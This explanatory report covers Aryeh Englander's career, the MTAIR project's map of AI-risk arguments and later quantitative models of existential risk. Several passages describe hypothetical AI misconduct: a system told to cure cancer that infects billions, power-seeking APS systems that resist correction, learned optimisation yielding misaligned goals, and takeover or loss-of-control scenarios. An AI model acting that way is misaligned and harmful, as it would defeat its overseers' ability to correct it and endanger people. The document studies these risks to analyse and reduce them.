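# Aryeh Englander: career, research and public views on AI risk

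## Who is Aryeh Englander, and how did Englander come to work on AI risk?

Aryeh Englander is a mathematician who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large research center in Maryland with close ties to the US government and military. He says he focuses on AI safety and AI risk analysis in his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He is also a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and he helped lead Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project that mapped the disputed questions about AI catastrophe.

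The catastrophe in question is usually human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and the risk of either is called an existential risk, or x-risk. Much of the debate concerns AI more capable than any in use today. Englander's 70-slide *Potential Risks From Advanced AI*, posted in April 2022, defines transformative AI as AI whose effect on society equals that of the industrial revolution, and high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do all human tasks and jobs. He calls these definitions very rough and adds that the differences mostly do not matter for an introductory talk.

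Englander's research also relies on the idea of a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. For example, the speed of AI progress is a crux for someone who worries about AI but would stop if they learned that progress will be slow. Englander eventually moved into decision analysis, the applied field of structuring a real decision, putting numbers on its uncertainties and comparing the options. In a forum comment collected in *All of Aryeh Englander's Comments + Replies*, he distinguishes this field from decision theory, the more abstract study of rational choice, and places decision analysis mostly in business, operations and policy.

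### Education and first contact with the field

Englander graduated summa cum laude from UMBC with degrees in mathematics and philosophy and a minor in computer science, according to a mid-2023 funding request posted under the username alenglander on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. In the request, he also says readers told him that several long analyses he had written earlier, mainly of debates in philosophy and religion, were unusually clear. He took this as a sign that he might have an advantage in sorting out the arguments over AI, since the method seemed to him much the same. His account helps explain why a mathematician at an engineering laboratory ended up studying how people disagree.

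Englander does not appear to have published any account of how he first became interested in AI safety. The earliest public trace of that interest is from June 2015, when he posted a question for Nate Soares during a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares had just become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the technical problems of long-term AI safety. Englander asked what MIRI planned to do to support the online communities from which it had drawn supporters and researchers. He named LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI of which he said he was a member, and "HPMOR", a Harry Potter fan fiction that introduced many readers to the same ideas. He believed that Soares had also come to MIRI through these communities.

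Englander's interest therefore dates from 2015 at the latest, six years before the doctorate. At that point he seems to have been following the subject as a reader. The question is about recruitment and community, and it doesn't suggest that he was doing AI safety research himself.

### Safety work at the Applied Physics Laboratory

Englander has not said publicly when he joined APL, where he works on applied mathematics and AI. In the Manifund request he said it had about 8,000 scientists, engineers and policy analysts. In 2019 Johns Hopkins APL's *APL's Chief of Intelligent Systems Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence* described a plan to make the laboratory a nationally recognised leader in AI. The laboratory's more recent overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers applications including undersea work, national security, health care and planetary defence.

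*IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance* gives the fullest public view of the engineering side of Englander's safety work. Wang and Englander wrote this survey for the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, which is concerned with whether people can rely on autonomous systems. The report is undated, but it describes roughly a decade of growth since deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, which suggests it was written in the early 2020s. They wrote it for the institute's managers, policy makers with a general knowledge of AI, and technical and academic readers. They define assurance as "justified confidence that the system will perform as expected".

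The overview's central comparison is with how engineers used to get that confidence. Designers worked with domain experts to list nearly everything that could go wrong. They designed against the list, formally verified what they could, and tested the system in conditions close to the real ones. If a problem persisted, they narrowed the settings in which the system could operate. This procedure suits an aircraft autopilot, because runways and open air are fairly constrained environments, but not a self-driving car in a busy city, where nobody can complete the list.

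Wang and Englander give further reasons why the old procedure is hard to apply to machine learning. A learning algorithm searches a huge space of possible solutions and may return one that surprises its designers. Their example comes from a game that AlphaGo won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in which professional observers took one of its moves for a coding error. Trained models are also too complex for a person to read. Some systems keep learning after deployment, so they come to differ somewhat from the version that engineers tested. When several AI systems interact with each other and with people, their combined behaviour is even harder to predict.

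The overview puts specification first among the problems that follow. Designers usually cannot write down exactly what they want, so they give the system a simpler stand-in objective, and a powerful optimiser is liable to find dangerous solutions that meet this objective but not the designers' actual aim. Englander used nearly the same words in the 2022 slides, once for present systems and once for future ones. His future example is an AI with roughly human-level planning and reasoning that is told to find a cure for cancer and decides to infect billions of people so that it can run experiments. He presents this as a scaled-up version of behaviour that researchers had already observed in existing systems.

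Wang and Englander treat researchers worried about global catastrophe as one of several communities working on AI safety, alongside computer scientists, safety engineers and ethicists, and they note that this community began on the internet. Englander's 2015 question suggests that he was already partly involved in it. He seems to have followed the same problem from assurance engineering into work on existential risk.

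Englander had also led an AI forecasting project for about a year, according to a forum comment he wrote before his doctorate. In the Manifund request, he describes leading a 15-person team, before the 2021 grant, on a project that later became MTAIR. These are very probably the same project.

### The 2021 grant

In *Crazy ideas sometimes do work*, a post of September 4, 2021, Englander recalls that three months earlier he had not even been thinking about a PhD. He knew, however, that organisations in effective altruism had sometimes paid for doctorates related to AI safety, and on a whim he emailed an unusual proposal to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. He proposed that the fund replace half of his income, instead of paying for the degree directly, so that he could work 20 hours a week at APL and spend the other 20 on a PhD. He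 did not expect the fund to agree, but it did two months later, after several conversations.

When Englander sent the email, he had no advisor and had not raised the plan with APL. The professor who taught him machine learning when he was an undergraduate had more or less promised to take him on if he ever wanted a PhD. Englander spent much of that summer deciding whether to accept or apply elsewhere, and accepted. APL allowed part-time work, but the arrangement still had to get through the laboratory's bureaucracy, including a conflict-of-interest check.

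The fund's payout report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), confirms that the grant was $100,000, about a tenth of the $982,469 that the fund gave to 18 grantees in that round. It lists two payout dates, July 2021 and October 2, 2021. Englander dates the grant to August 2021, which fits the sequence in his post, and says it was meant to cover two years.

Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, called the grant "quite marginal". He thought it might be a bad idea because Englander would do less work at APL, some of which might have been directly useful, and would spend a great deal of time on a degree from a university with little name recognition outside APL. He saw a case for it because he thought APL might well become a major player in AI and wanted people there who understood AI safety. According to Englander, APL valued doctorates so highly that he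 would need one to lead an AI safety project.

Several of the reasons for the grant relied on what Englander told the fund. According to Hubinger's write-up, he said that APL thought well of UMBC and that he planned to stay at the laboratory for quite some time. Hubinger describes the grant as an investment in Englander's ability to support AI safety at APL. By that reasoning, the grant succeeds only if Englander stays at APL and the degree gives him more influence there.

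### From computer science to risk analysis

Englander started in UMBC's computer science department, intending to work on technical AI safety. On his advisors' advice, he later moved to the Information Systems department and changed his subject to risk and decision analysis, with existential risk from AI as the main application. The Manifund request lists three advisors: Tim Oates, a machine learning researcher at UMBC; Jimmy Foulds, also at UMBC, who works on probabilistic models and Bayesian inference; and David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge. Englander has not named the professor who made the standing offer, but Oates, who has worked in machine learning for decades, fits the description.

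The advisors may have prompted the change, but Englander had been leaning that way for some time. In his comment about the forecasting project, he answered a question addressed to Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, about what kinds of people AI forecasting needed. Englander said it needed professional risk analysts and people trained in expert elicitation, the structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. He wrote that doing that properly is hard, and cited his year on the project as relevant experience. In a later comment he said that decision analysis overlapped with much of what effective altruists and LessWrong users discussed, but that the two groups seemed to have little contact. He wanted to bring some decision analysts in, and his new doctoral subject fell roughly between the two areas.

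A second grant let Englander switch to full-time doctoral research. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave MTAIR a substantial sum through a programme in which outside people recommended grants. Englander had originally chosen a part-time PhD because he believed a full-time one would mean resigning from APL, and he learned only later that the laboratory offered educational leave. For the Long-Term Future Fund, the switch meant that the research got more of his time, but it presumably also reduced his work at APL further, which Hubinger had worried about.

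By mid-2023 the two grants had paid for a good deal of research time and three university courses, two of them undergraduate prerequisites. Much of the research was still unpublished. Englander listed one co-authored article on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations) and a few related posts on LessWrong.

### The 2023 funding request and the position since

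The Manifund request is undated, but Englander must have written it around the middle of 2023, because he writes that his money from the Long-Term Future Fund would run out at the end of that August and that he was waiting for a decision on renewal. He had also applied to a funding round run by the Nonlinear Network. On Manifund he offered donors options ranging from $60,000 for six months of part-time research to $375,000 for two years of full-time research. As in 2021, most of the money in each option would have replaced his pay from APL.

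Englander repeated his argument from 2021 that a PhD of any sort would make it much easier to propose projects on existential risk at APL, or to influence its policy analyses. He also made a case for the research itself, arguing that better methods for making decisions under extreme uncertainty would be useful well beyond AI, and that a clear account of the cruxes in the AI debate could help experts as well as the public, because the debate confuses even the experts.

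The outcomes of the three applications are not publicly known. Ryan Kidd asked in a Manifund comment when Englander expected to hear from the Long-Term Future Fund and whether the Nonlinear application had succeeded, but received no public answer.

Englander kept posting after the old grant was due to end. Englander's LessWrong profile lists several posts from the spring and summer of 2024, including one that invited readers to list their own cruxes about AI risk and a digest of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The latest two posts there are short pieces from September 5, 2024. The last post listed on the Effective Altruism Forum is from June 2023.

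The evidence about Englander's current job and degree is thin. According to his LessWrong profile, he works on applied mathematics and AI at APL and is pursuing a PhD in Information Systems at UMBC. His Manifund profile also lists AI risk research at APL and work on the PhD. Neither profile is dated, and people often leave such profiles unchanged for years. If both are still accurate, Englander has stayed at the laboratory, as he told the fund he would, and has not finished the degree.

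## What was the MTAIR project, and what was Englander's part in it?

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah posted on the AI Alignment Forum in August 2019. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”*, 2019). Cottier and Shah wrote in the post, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), that people had written many arguments for AI risk but much less about why anyone should favour one over another. They drew the diagram to help researchers find where they actually disagreed.

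Most boxes in the diagram hold questions, such as whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal, whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, and whether current machine learning methods can scale up to human level. Arrows marked yes, no or defer lead from each question to the other questions, failure scenarios and research approaches that the answer supports. For example, someone who expects a sudden jump has less reason to rely on correcting mistakes along the way. Cottier and Shah left out premises that most AI safety researchers already accepted, and they warned that the arrows show flows of evidence rather than strict logical implications.

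They made the diagram in Google Drawings, so readers could follow the arrows but could not enter a probability and see what changed. Commenters also pointed out that it did not cover when AGI might arrive, whether developers would be careful, or how people might misuse AI. One of the two authors replied that they had chosen the scope partly out of personal interest, and that other people were already working on larger and more detailed models. MTAIR was probably one of these, since Cottier was on its team.

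MTAIR set out to add hypotheses and newer research. It also aimed to turn the drawing into a working model where users could enter probabilities and calculate how likely various catastrophes were.

### From a one-year APL project to a 150-page report

The project began at APL under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" APL paid for one year of work, and people from outside the laboratory volunteered. The team's acknowledgments list seven members at APL: Englander, Randy Saunders, Joe Bernstein, Lauren Ice, Sam Barham, Julie Marble and Seth Weiner. They list nine from outside: Daniel Eth, David Manheim, Cottier, Sammy Martin, Jérémy Perret, Issa Rice, Ross Gruetzemacher, Alexis Carlier and Jaime Sevilla. Englander later described leading a 15-person team, close to the 16 people listed.

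When APL's money ran out, the outside members continued with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, except Eth, whom the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, funded. Englander continued under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. The FTX Future Fund grant came later, through Manheim, according to alenglander.

By the summer of 2021 Eth, Manheim and Englander were leading the project together. The team then published its map in eight posts, starting with an introduction on August 16. The series page, Davidmanheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, gives the authors of each post (the username is Manheim's):

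| Part | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to the project | Manheim, Englander |
| 2 | Analogies and general assumptions about intelligence | Rice, Martin |
| 3 | Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Eth |
| 4 | Takeoff speeds and discontinuities | Martin, Eth |
| 5 | Risks from learned optimisation | Cottier |
| 6 | The effect of safety research | Cottier |
| 7 | Failure modes | Cottier, Eth, Martin |
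| 8 | Eliciting expert opinion | Manheim |

Englander is credited as an author of the introduction but not of any of the posts that explain individual parts of the map. According to the introduction, the people who built each part also wrote about it, and Eth led the work of combining the parts. Manheim, Gruetzemacher and Marble worked on the elicitation methods. Englander's main contribution therefore seems to have been starting and running the project at APL and then helping to lead it, while others did most of the detailed mapping that the team published. The bylines may understate Englander's contribution somewhat, because they don't show who supplied ideas or edited drafts.

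The team collected its work in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, a report of about 150 pages posted on June 19, 2022. Its authors are Sam Clarke, Cottier, Englander, Eth, Manheim, Samuel Dylan Martin and Rice. They are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much each wrote.

### How the map works

The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing decision models and running calculations on them. Each node is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. Some boxes are modules, which open to show a smaller map. Small squares combine nodes with AND, OR or NOT.

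An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should affect the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For instance, some researchers argue that the human neocortex has much the same structure throughout. If they are right, intelligence may rest on a fairly simple algorithm that engineers could find and scale up. The structure of the neocortex is therefore evidence about how hard AI progress will be, even though it doesn't cause that progress to be fast or slow.

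The map handles such analogies with a naive Bayes classifier, a standard method for combining pieces of evidence. It compares a world where it is easy to improve an AI that has already reached roughly human level with a world where it is hard. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

*new odds of "easy" = old odds × ratio for claim 1 × ratio for claim 2 × …*

Each ratio is the claim's probability in the easy world divided by its probability in the hard world. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks a uniform neocortex is twice as likely in the easy world. If they learn that the neocortex is uniform, their probability of "easy" rises from 50% to about 67%. Someone who thinks we can learn nothing about AI from brains would set the ratio at one and stay at 50%.

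This is useful because it separates disagreement about whether a claim about the brain is true from disagreement about whether it matters for AI, which people often confuse. But the method assumes that the claims are independent within each world. That is doubtful here because evidence from the human brain and evidence from human evolution overlap a good deal, so the model could count some of it twice.

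The arrows also cannot form a loop. Early AI might speed up economic growth, which would pay for more computing power, which would lead to better AI. The team acknowledged that its model handles this kind of feedback poorly.

### From hardware to catastrophe

The top level of the map runs roughly from left to right, starting with what determines when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. The team's definition of HLMI is narrower than the one in Englander's slides. It covers almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, including those a machine could quickly learn.

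One input is the computing power a project could buy in a given year, which the model estimates by dividing the project's budget by the price of computing. The price keeps falling until the long trend towards denser chips ends, then changes at a new, uncertain rate. The budget starts from the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and can rise sharply if companies or governments race each other. For example, a large government project could spend about 1% of the richest country's GDP, a figure the team based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

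The model then includes several routes to HLMI, such as current deep learning and emulating a whole human brain. Each route needs enough hardware and the right software, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. The team recognized that picking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to give an estimate that is too early, while waiting for the last of several requirements tends to give one that is too late. They did not know which error was larger and corrected for neither.

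This is an inside view, an estimate based on the details of the case. The model averages it with outside views, which draw on how other technologies developed and on trends in AI progress and automation. The weights in this average depend on which forecasting methods have worked best for other technologies.

The middle of the map covers what happens around the time HLMI arrives. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) examined takeoff, meaning how quickly AI abilities grow at that stage and whether they jump. The answer depends partly on the analogies described above and partly on whether AI research has bottlenecks that intelligence alone cannot remove, such as the need to run slow experiments in the physical world.

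Learned optimisation is a separate worry about this stage. Training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Cottier and Shah's diagram already included this problem, with human evolution as the example. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who pursue pleasure even when that doesn't lead to children.

Safety research enters from the top of the map and can lower the risk in two ways. Researchers might work out how to align HLMI before anyone builds it, or they might build systems that people can correct as they go. The most detailed example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train an AI to imitate a person working with a team of AI assistants, and then to repeat the process with the improved AI. In the model this succeeds only if three things are true:

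- the research is finished before someone builds unaligned HLMI;
- the resulting system can compete with less safe ones on cost and ability;
- a system that does perfectly on the training objective really would be trying to do what its overseers want.

The team said this part of the map was much less finished than the others. They could not tell from published work how several research programmes were supposed to reduce risk, and they had no good way to represent partial success. The map also left out the possibility that humanity might agree never to build HLMI.

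The rest of the model feeds into the failure modes, which Cottier, Eth and Martin call its principal outputs in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021). There are two main failure modes. In "catastrophically misaligned HLMI", one system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. "Loss of control" covers more gradual failures that need no single takeover, in which people come to depend on AI systems that slowly drift away from what those people want.

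### One chain through the map

The introduction gives an example of how the questions connect. People disagree about whether HLMI will act as an agent with goals of its own. If it does, it is more plausible that it would try to modify itself or design a successor. People also disagree about whether it could succeed, and the answer helps determine whether a very fast takeoff is possible. A fast takeoff would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes, making catastrophe more likely.

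An example with numbers invented for this report shows why the team wanted to quantify this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will be an agent and a 60% chance that, if so, it could improve itself. The chance of both is 30%. If a fast takeoff has a 70% chance when both are true and a 10% chance otherwise, its overall chance is 28%. If catastrophe has a 40% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slow one, its overall chance is about 18%.

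If the same person becomes 90% confident that HLMI will be an agent, the overall chance rises only to about 23%. In this example, a large disagreement about agency makes a fairly small difference to the conclusion because so many later steps are also uncertain. Agency could matter more in the full map, since it may affect the risk through other routes. A finished quantitative model would let people check which of their disagreements matter most, which is hard to do by reading arguments.

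### What the team finished

The team completed a first version of the qualitative map, although some parts were thin. It also made a good start on the software, including a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers and get updated results. But most of the numbers meant to make the model useful for decisions were still missing.

The team planned to ask experts whether the map's structure was right, and then to ask for their probabilities. Analytica would run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the experts' estimates, to show the range of possible results. The team also wanted the model to include "meta-uncertainties", general reasons to trust its results less, such as the poor record of long-term forecasting and the chance that the map leaves out something important.

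The team first had to find out whether experts used terms the same way, because averaging their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive is of little use if they define HLMI differently. Manheim, Gruetzemacher and Marble borrowed a method from sociology and anthropology called pile sorting. They would give an expert cards with terms from AI safety, ask the expert to group them, and discuss the reasons for each grouping. When the last post came out in 2021, they had tried this only within the team.

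They also had not settled who counts as an expert. AI safety researchers know the concepts best, but people who already worry about a risk are more likely to have studied it, so asking only safety researchers would bias the results. Machine learning researchers might be better judges of some questions, and generalist forecasters might be better at producing accurate probabilities. The team accepted that the conceptual map might be more valuable than any numbers.

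The 2022 report's summary describes an "initial" software version that can take in probability estimates, but it mentions no results from expert elicitation. MTAIR is best understood as a map of the debate with software for forecasting, and it did not produce its own estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Englander's later research, including a quantitative model from 2023, went further toward such an estimate.

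### What readers objected to

Most of the comments on the posts were friendly, and many of the objections concerned individual nodes. One reader questioned the argument that brain design must be simple because the human genome is small, since much of the information that shapes a brain could come from the environment. A team member replied that the model did not endorse the argument and included it only because it might be a crux for someone. This is a fair defence of a map of disagreements, but it also means that the map's size is little evidence of how strong the case for AI risk is, because the map includes weak arguments too.

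Another reader thought the node about whether machine learning shows "easy" improvements was ambiguous, because it could refer to today's algorithms or to whatever algorithms eventually produce HLMI. Someone who thinks today's methods are a dead end but expects one big discovery to change everything would answer differently in the two cases. The team mostly agreed and said later posts went into more detail. The objection is serious for a project like this because two people could give that node the same probability while meaning different things.

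A third reader said the map had missed a possible route to HLMI. Researchers might record human brain activity and train a neural network to predict it, hoping the network would pick up some of the brain's methods. The reply was that this technically fell under "other methods", but the model did not handle approaches between its categories well.

The most practical complaint was that the work was hard to use. One commenter called the series underrated and suggested that its length and density were putting people off. They wanted an interactive website where readers could explore the graph, see the explanation for each node and enter their own numbers. The team answered that the Analytica model already did most of this, although some descriptions were missing and the web version was clunky. However, the model was available only privately, and editing all of it required an expensive licence.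 Another reader later couldn't find a readable image of the full map, the project's main product, in either the posts or the report.

### Meyer's attempt to automate the work

Valentin Meyer took up the problem of labour in a master's thesis in Philosophy and Economics at the University of Bayreuth, dated May 26, 2025. The thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into probability models.

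Meyer's system first uses a language model to extract the claims from a text and arrange them in ArgDown, an existing notation that sets out an argument as an indented list. The model then adds probabilities in BayesDown, Meyer's extension of ArgDown. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph without loops in which each node has a probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Meyer tested the system mainly on Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, and he reports that it did in minutes what would take weeks by hand. He says that extraction remains imperfect and that his validation is preliminary.

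Meyer criticises MTAIR in a chapter called *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. He estimates that formalising a single argument by hand took between 200 and 400 hours of expert time, though the team does not seem to have published a figure of its own. He also says that the models were hard to update and that few people could use them because they needed Analytica. Readers had also complained about access in the comments.

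Meyer also overstates MTAIR's progress in the chapter. He writes that the team gathered probabilities through structured interviews with experts, but the team wrote in its own posts that it had not yet used its elicitation methods with anyone outside the project. He also writes that each model represented only one worldview, whereas the team wanted people with different views to put their own estimates into a shared map.

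AMTAIR and MTAIR diagrams also have to be read differently. Meyer adapted ArgDown so that its links represent causes, while an arrow in MTAIR needs to show only that one thing is evidence about another, so the argument from the neocortex would be awkward to represent in Meyer's system. AMTAIR also starts from what an author has written down, whereas much of the MTAIR team's work was comparing authors who disagreed and looking for the assumption behind the disagreement, often one that none of them had stated. Extracting individual arguments faster would save a lot of time, but someone would still have to do that comparison.

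## How does Englander's later research put numbers on AI risk?

Englander's doctoral research examines how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether anyone can quantify that likelihood and the uncertainty around it, and how to make good decisions if nobody can. The Manifund request describes the work as largely an expansion of MTAIR, whose map of the debate still lacked experts' probabilities. In the 2023 essay *p(doom)*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes the dissertation as an attempt at serious calculations with proper confidence intervals. The title is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Englander also wanted estimates for lesser catastrophes.

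Englander published most of his work on quantifying AI risk in 2023. He published a co-written post about alien civilisations in January, a co-written model of AI risk on August 25, and a short overview of his method two days later.

### Carlsmith's chain of claims

Martin, Chrisman and Englander present the model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). Sammy Martin had worked on the MTAIR map, and Lonnie Chrisman is chief technology officer of Lumina, which makes the Analytica software. The three do not say who did which part. Their model, with about 150 objects, is much smaller than the map and starts from one argument instead of the whole debate.

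That argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties, which he set out in a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, they make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Since power helps with almost any objective, an APS system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek it and to resist correction, whereas contamination from a nuclear meltdown doesn't resist being cleaned up.

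Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. These are the numbers in his 2021 report, with 2070 as the deadline:

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look useful | 40% | 21% |
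| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Multiplying makes it easy to see how much a disagreement changes the result. Someone who puts the third claim at 80% instead of 40%, and agrees with everything else, gets about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, an online summary.

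Some readers thought 5% was far too low. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one wrote that the world already looked headed for this catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it. The reader asked what evidence would raise the estimate above about 6% if present evidence could not.

### From single numbers to distributions

Users of the 2023 model can set their own probabilities for the six claims with sliders. One set of entries in the post gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe, which Martin and colleagues say many AI safety specialists would consider ultra-optimistic. Open Philanthropy had also asked several reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their numbers. Their median estimate was 9.15%, though the estimates varied enormously. A few reviewers did not give a complete set because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided the problem.

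Martin and colleagues did not think one average could credibly represent such different opinions, so they fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each claim. They used a logit-normal distribution, a bell curve on the log-odds scale, which keeps every value between 0 and 100%. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values for the six claims and multiplied them to produce a range of probabilities of catastrophe. About 10% of these probabilities were above 17%, and about 5% were above 27%.

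The post gives the simulation too much credit by treating these figures as shares of experts, so that one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. Another graph implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' median of 9.15%. The mismatch probably arises because the model draws the six answers independently. Real people who are worried about one step tend to be worried about the others too. The simulation mostly produces imaginary experts who are worried about some steps but not others, and one low answer is enough to make the whole product small.

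### Adding the outside view

Carlsmith's chain is an inside view. Martin and colleagues also wanted to include outside views, as the MTAIR map did, and they discuss five comparisons with similar cases or predictions:

- Humans displaced other species because they were more intelligent, and AI could do the same to humans.
- Past predictions of human extinction have often been wrong, partly because forecasters underestimate how hard people work to avoid a disaster they can see coming.
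- It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important century in history, although economic growth is already so fast by historical standards that some dramatic change looks likely.
- Forecasts that rely on abstract concepts, with no feedback from experience, have a poor record.
- People have often overestimated how much a new technology would change society, and AI has disappointed its enthusiasts before.

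The user turns considerations like these into a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that they imply no risk and 1 means certain catastrophe. The user then decides how much the inside view should count. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so a weight of 3 on Carlsmith's chain makes it count three times as much. Martin and colleagues don't write out the formula, but the natural reading is a weighted average:

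*combined risk = (weight × inside estimate + outside estimate) ÷ (weight + 1)*

If the inside estimate is 5%, the outside estimate is 1% and the weight is 3, the combined risk is (3 × 5% + 1%) ÷ 4, or 4%. With equal weights it would be 3%. Someone who finds the comparison with other species convincing might set the outside estimate at 20% instead, which gives 8.75% with a weight of 3 and 12.5% with equal weights.

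If the formula is a plain average, an outside estimate of zero would lower the 5% only to 3.75% at a weight of 3. Sceptics who think arguments of this kind are almost always wrong would have to change the weight as well, and the model provides no evidence about what the weight should be. Martin and colleagues present the procedure as a first attempt at a hard problem.

### The flaw of averages

The January post explains why it can matter so much whether a model uses single numbers or distributions. Lumina first published it on its blog as *Is the Fermi Paradox due to the Flaw of Averages?* The "flaw of averages" is Sam Savage's name for the mistake of replacing each uncertain quantity with one best guess and trusting the answer. The post reviews a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that this mistake explains the Fermi paradox.

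Their simplest example has nine factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a given star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so we should expect about 100 civilisations, and the probability that we are alone is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the probability that we are alone rises to 21%.

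The expected number of civilisations is still 100 in the second case, but that average now depends on a small share of draws in which most of the factors are high and the galaxy is crowded. The median draw gives about nine civilisations, and about a quarter of draws give fewer than one. The calculation with single numbers gives the right average but greatly underestimates the chance of an empty galaxy.

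With realistic ranges for the factors, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that no other detectable civilisation exists in the galaxy at about 52%. Lumina's reconstruction gives 48% or 84%, depending on which of the paper's two treatments of the origin of life it uses. The post's authors thought both treatments were too extreme, because under each one life very likely starts either almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Milder assumptions gave 17% and 23%, which still supported the general conclusion.

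Readers of the version on LessWrong were less impressed. One argued that the 2018 paper avoids the real dispute, which is whether the usual values for the factors are far too high. Anyone could give the optimists and the pessimists a 50% chance each of being right and conclude that there is about a 50% chance we are alone. This is a fair warning for AI risk too, because fitting a distribution to a disagreement describes the range of views without showing which is right.

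It is hard to tell how much of this post is Englander's work. Lumina lists Chrisman, Englander, the independent researcher Yaakov Trachtman and Lumina's founder, Max Henrion, as authors, but doesn't say what each contributed. Lumina probably did most of the reconstruction, which uses its software. The group was also exploring a similar analysis of AI risk.

### Does uncertainty make AI look safer?

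Carlsmith's risk estimate is also a product of uncertain factors. Bates applied the same correction to it in *Dissolving AI Risk* and concluded that people should move towards the lower end of their existing estimates. The 2023 model reproduces the effect. With Carlsmith's numbers and no added uncertainty, the estimated risk is 5%. As the uncertainty about each number grows, the median falls to about 0.75%.

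Martin and colleagues argue that this fall is an illusion. For example, a catastrophe that needs two steps, each with a 50% chance, has a 25% risk. If we are unsure about each step and think its true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median drops to 9%, but the mean is still 25%, and the mean is what matters to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

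The Fermi case is different because it concerns the probability that the number of civilisations is below one. That probability depends on the low end of the distribution, which does change when the factors become more uncertain.

The illusion reverses when the argument starts from what survival requires. Suppose that humanity survives only if two safeguards both work, and that each has a 10% or 90% chance of working. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so uncertainty seems to make catastrophe more likely. Nate Soares sees the problem roughly this way, as a list of things that must all go right. Others think that humanity usually muddles through without meeting any such list of conditions. Martin and colleagues treat the choice between these framings as uncertain too, and suggest building both kinds of model.

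Their defence of the mean depends on the steps being independent. In the two-step example, suppose instead that the steps are either both 10% likely or both 90% likely. The risk is then 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their six estimates are probably related, but their model leaves this out. If experts who are right to worry about one step are usually right to worry about the rest, the model's estimate is too low.

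Bates's practical advice holds up better than the lower estimate. He wanted funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and a wide spread is a good reason to do that even if the mean doesn't change.

### Estimating p(doom) for a decision

Two days after the model appeared, Englander's *High level overview on how to go about estimating "p(doom)" or the like* described how he would use such estimates. It began as a comment on Marcus's essay. Englander says the general approach is standard probabilistic risk assessment, but that some details are his own or disputed and that he hasn't worked out how to do all of it properly.

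1. Decide which probabilities would change the decision. Someone might accept only mild restrictions on AI if the risk is below 10%, for example, and much more costly ones if it is above.
2. Find a plausible range, using a weighted average of expert judgments, models and other forecasts.
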